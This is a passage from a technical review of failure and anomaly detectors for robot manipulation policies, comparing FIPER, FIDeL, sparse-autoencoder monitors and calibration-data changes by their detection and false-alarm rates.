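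Entropy has an advantage over variance when a task allows several good movements. Suppose a policy has two clear plans, with half the chunks going left around an obstacle through one cell and half going right through another. The cells are far apart, so the variance is large, but the entropy is only 1 bit. If the policy has no clear plan and the chunks spread evenly over eight neighbouring cells, the variance may be smaller but the entropy is 3 bits.

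The tests changed block sizes, target positions, the shape of a T-shaped object, the position and twist of a rope, or the starting pose of a chair. These changes are physical as well as visual, and the robot often has to move differently to succeed. The table shows detection rates, with false-alarm rates in brackets.

| Task | Novelty alone | Uncertainty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks (simulated) | 92% (74%) | 76% (46%) | 75% (43%) |
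| Stacking blocks (simulated) | 98% (58%) | 84% (39%) | 84% (38%) |
| Pushing a T-shaped object (simulated) | 80% (69%) | 99% (57%) | 98% (56%) |
| Folding a rope (real) | 77% (33%) | 100% (36%) | 100% (30%) |
| Pushing a chair (real) | 98% (39%) | 100% (40%) | 100% (7%) |
| Average | 89% (55%) | 92% (44%) | 92% (35%) |

Requiring both the uncertainty and novelty scores, rather than uncertainty alone, reduced the average false alarm rate from 44% to 35%. Most of that reduction came from the chair task, where the rate fell from 40% to 7%. But that task had only about 13 successful test rollouts, so the drop means roughly four fewer false alarms. In the three simulated tasks, which had 1,500 test rollouts in total, adding the novelty score lowered the rate by only 1 to 3 percentage points.

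The novelty score probably added so little because it was nearly always above its threshold, so requiring it as well as uncertainty couldn't remove many false alarms. With the type of threshold used for the last column, an alarm from either score would have flagged 95% of successes, while requiring both flagged 35%. The two scores' false-alarm rates must therefore add up to at least 130%, provided both rules used the same settings. If uncertainty alone had a rate of about 44%, as in the table, novelty must have flagged at least 86% of successes.

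The combination looks more useful with stricter thresholds. When FIPER required both scores, it detected 72% of failures with 16% false alarms, using a conformal threshold that varies over time. At similar false-alarm rates, logpZO on the same policy features detected only 55% (16% false alarms), and STAC, which checks whether successive action plans agree, detected 52% (17%). Römer and colleagues don't report results for the uncertainty score alone at this stricter setting, so that score may account for much of the improvement.

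### False alarms in the changed scenes

The average novelty and uncertainty scores were clearly higher for failures in unchanged scenes than for successes in changed ones, but the individual scores could still overlap a lot. For example, PCA-kmeans, a distance score on the same policy features, had a larger average gap between failures and successes than some better detectors, yet it flagged 76% of successful rollouts.

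Römer and colleagues don't give separate false-alarm rates for changed and unchanged scenes, but we can estimate them for the sorting task. The policy succeeded about 89 times with the original set-up and 171 times with altered blocks or targets. The false-alarm rate over all these successes was 43%, or about 112 false alarms. If 10% of the successes with the original set-up raised a false alarm, about 60% of those with the altered set-up did. So FIPER still seems to react strongly to changes that the policy can handle.

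The novelty score alone also raised too many false alarms in unchanged scenes. It flagged 74% of the sorting successes, or about 192 rollouts. Even if those included all 171 successes with the altered set-up, at least 21 of the 89 successes with the original set-up (24%) were flagged, while the target was 10% or less. One reason may be that the same 50 rollouts were used to train the novelty network and set its threshold. The network's errors are smaller on its training data, so a threshold set on that data is too low for new rollouts. Some of the false alarms in the changed scenes may have the same cause, which would make them weak evidence about the features.

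Römer and colleagues also tried the novelty score on raw images and found that the policy's features worked significantly better. They argue that training on the task removes visual details that don't matter to the policy. This fits the invariance argument, but they give no figures for the comparison, and raw pixels are a weak baseline. Comparing the policy's ResNet-18 with one without task training would have shown whether task training itself reduces false alarms.

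### Image patches and a filter for harmless changes

FIDeL, a monitor that doesn't need access to the policy, starts with a generic image encoder and then tries to discard harmless alarms. In *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering*, Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026) use either ResNet-18 or DINOv2 to turn each camera frame into a grid of patch vectors. They store each feature's mean and standard deviation across successful demonstrations, for every patch and time step.

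For a new frame, FIDeL finds the cheapest way to match its patches to the stored ones. This is called optimal transport. If $c_{pq}$ is the distance between new patch $p$ and stored patch $q$, and $\gamma_{pq}$ is how much of $p$ gets matched to $q$, the cost is

$$W_t = \min_{\gamma} \sum_{p,q} \gamma_{pq}\, c_{pq}.$$

FIDeL calculates this cost for every time step in the stored demonstrations and uses the lowest one. A robot therefore doesn't look abnormal just because it is slower than the demonstrator.

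If a stored image has a cup in one patch and bare table in the next, and the new image has them swapped, comparing each patch only with the one in the same place gives two large differences. Optimal transport matches cup to cup and table to table, so the total difference is close to zero. This makes the score less sensitive to small shifts of the camera or the objects, but it may also miss a cup that the robot has put down in the wrong place. Rolland and colleagues acknowledge that this tolerance can hide small misalignments.

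When enough patches exceed their conformal thresholds, a vision-language model (Qwen 2.5, with seven billion parameters) checks whether the anomaly matters. Its input is a description of the task, the current frame, the matching frame from a demonstration and a map of the most unusual patches. The model should let the robot continue if a person is walking past in the background, but confirm the alarm if the robot has spilled a cup.

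Rolland and colleagues tested this on ten tasks with a real arm and on a soldering task. When they counted harmless anomalies as normal instead of as things to detect, the share of normal frames that the unfiltered monitor passed fell by 23% on the soldering task. With the filter, FIDeL detected 85.8% of failures and passed 74.8% of normal frames, a false-alarm rate of 25.2%. Overall accuracy improved, but the text doesn't give the false-alarm rate before filtering, so we can't calculate how many false alarms the filter removed.

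These rates are per frame, so most successful rollouts would probably contain at least one false alarm. The filter also rejected a few real failures in the soldering task. It has to run after every possible alarm, so an overly sensitive first stage would slow the whole system.

The study doesn't compare ResNet-18 with DINOv2 or report which encoder produced which result, so it can't show whether a better encoder would have reduced the need for the filter. FIDeL's patch score detected anomalies better than logpZO, with an AUROC of 70.5 against 65.2 on the ten tasks and 86.7 against 82.6 on soldering, but these results counted harmless anomalies as correct detections.

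The ten tasks also can't show whether a policy would have coped with the changes, because a person controlled the robot in all of them. Only the soldering task used a learned policy, ACT. The "harmless" labels therefore reflect human judgement about the scene. A person may consider an extra screw on the table harmless even though it would confuse a policy, and the vision-language model could make the same mistake.

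### A different feature source or a second signal

The recent paper *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* reports fewer false alarms when a monitor uses sparse features instead of raw vectors from the same layers. The researchers moved and turned objects in four LIBERO tasks until π0.5 failed in 30% of its attempts. A monitor on the raw vectors detected 95% of failures with 6% false alarms, while a monitor on sparse features, which a sparse autoencoder extracted from those vectors, detected 99% with 3%.

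The sparse monitor had half the false-alarm rate of the other monitor, but the difference was only 3 percentage points. For OpenVLA, false alarms fell from 7% to 5% in two groups of tasks and rose from 2% to 3% in a third. The sparse monitor also received information about how often each feature switched on and off, which the other monitor didn't, and this may explain part of the improvement.

Changing the monitor's data can improve detection without a new feature source or a second signal. Rajaprakash and colleagues kept the probe from *SAFE* but added rollouts with extra objects and reworded instructions. They measured performance by the area under the curve of detection rate against false-alarm rate. They computed it using only their calibrated thresholds, so 0.5 doesn't mean chance. For OpenVLA in simulation, the area rose from 0.59 to 0.68 when they added the extra rollouts only to calibration,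 and to 0.80 when they also added them to training. For π0-FAST on a real arm, it rose from 0.55 to 0.66 with the rollouts in calibration only, and to 0.67 with them in both. They don't report false alarms separately for the changed scenes in which the policy succeeded, so the improvement could come from more detections, fewer false alarms or both.

The largest published reduction in false alarms came from scoring actions instead of novelty. In Agia and colleagues' box-closing task, this lowered the false alarm rate with new box sizes from 100% to 6–7%. No encoder comparison has shown a reduction nearly as large, but none has yet measured false alarms under purely visual changes.

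A signal from the actions therefore seems a better first remedy for these false alarms than a different layer or encoder. It is less clear whether to combine it with novelty, since FIPER's results suggest that uncertainty about actions accounted for most of its performance. Seligmann and colleagues raise an alarm when either score is high, but this can add false alarms, as Agia also warns. In FIPER's tests, raising an alarm on either score flagged at least 57% of successes with every type of threshold.

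Requiring both signals has the opposite weakness. If a policy treats a paper cup exactly like a ceramic mug, its planned actions may all agree, and FIPER would not raise an alarm no matter how unfamiliar the cup looks.
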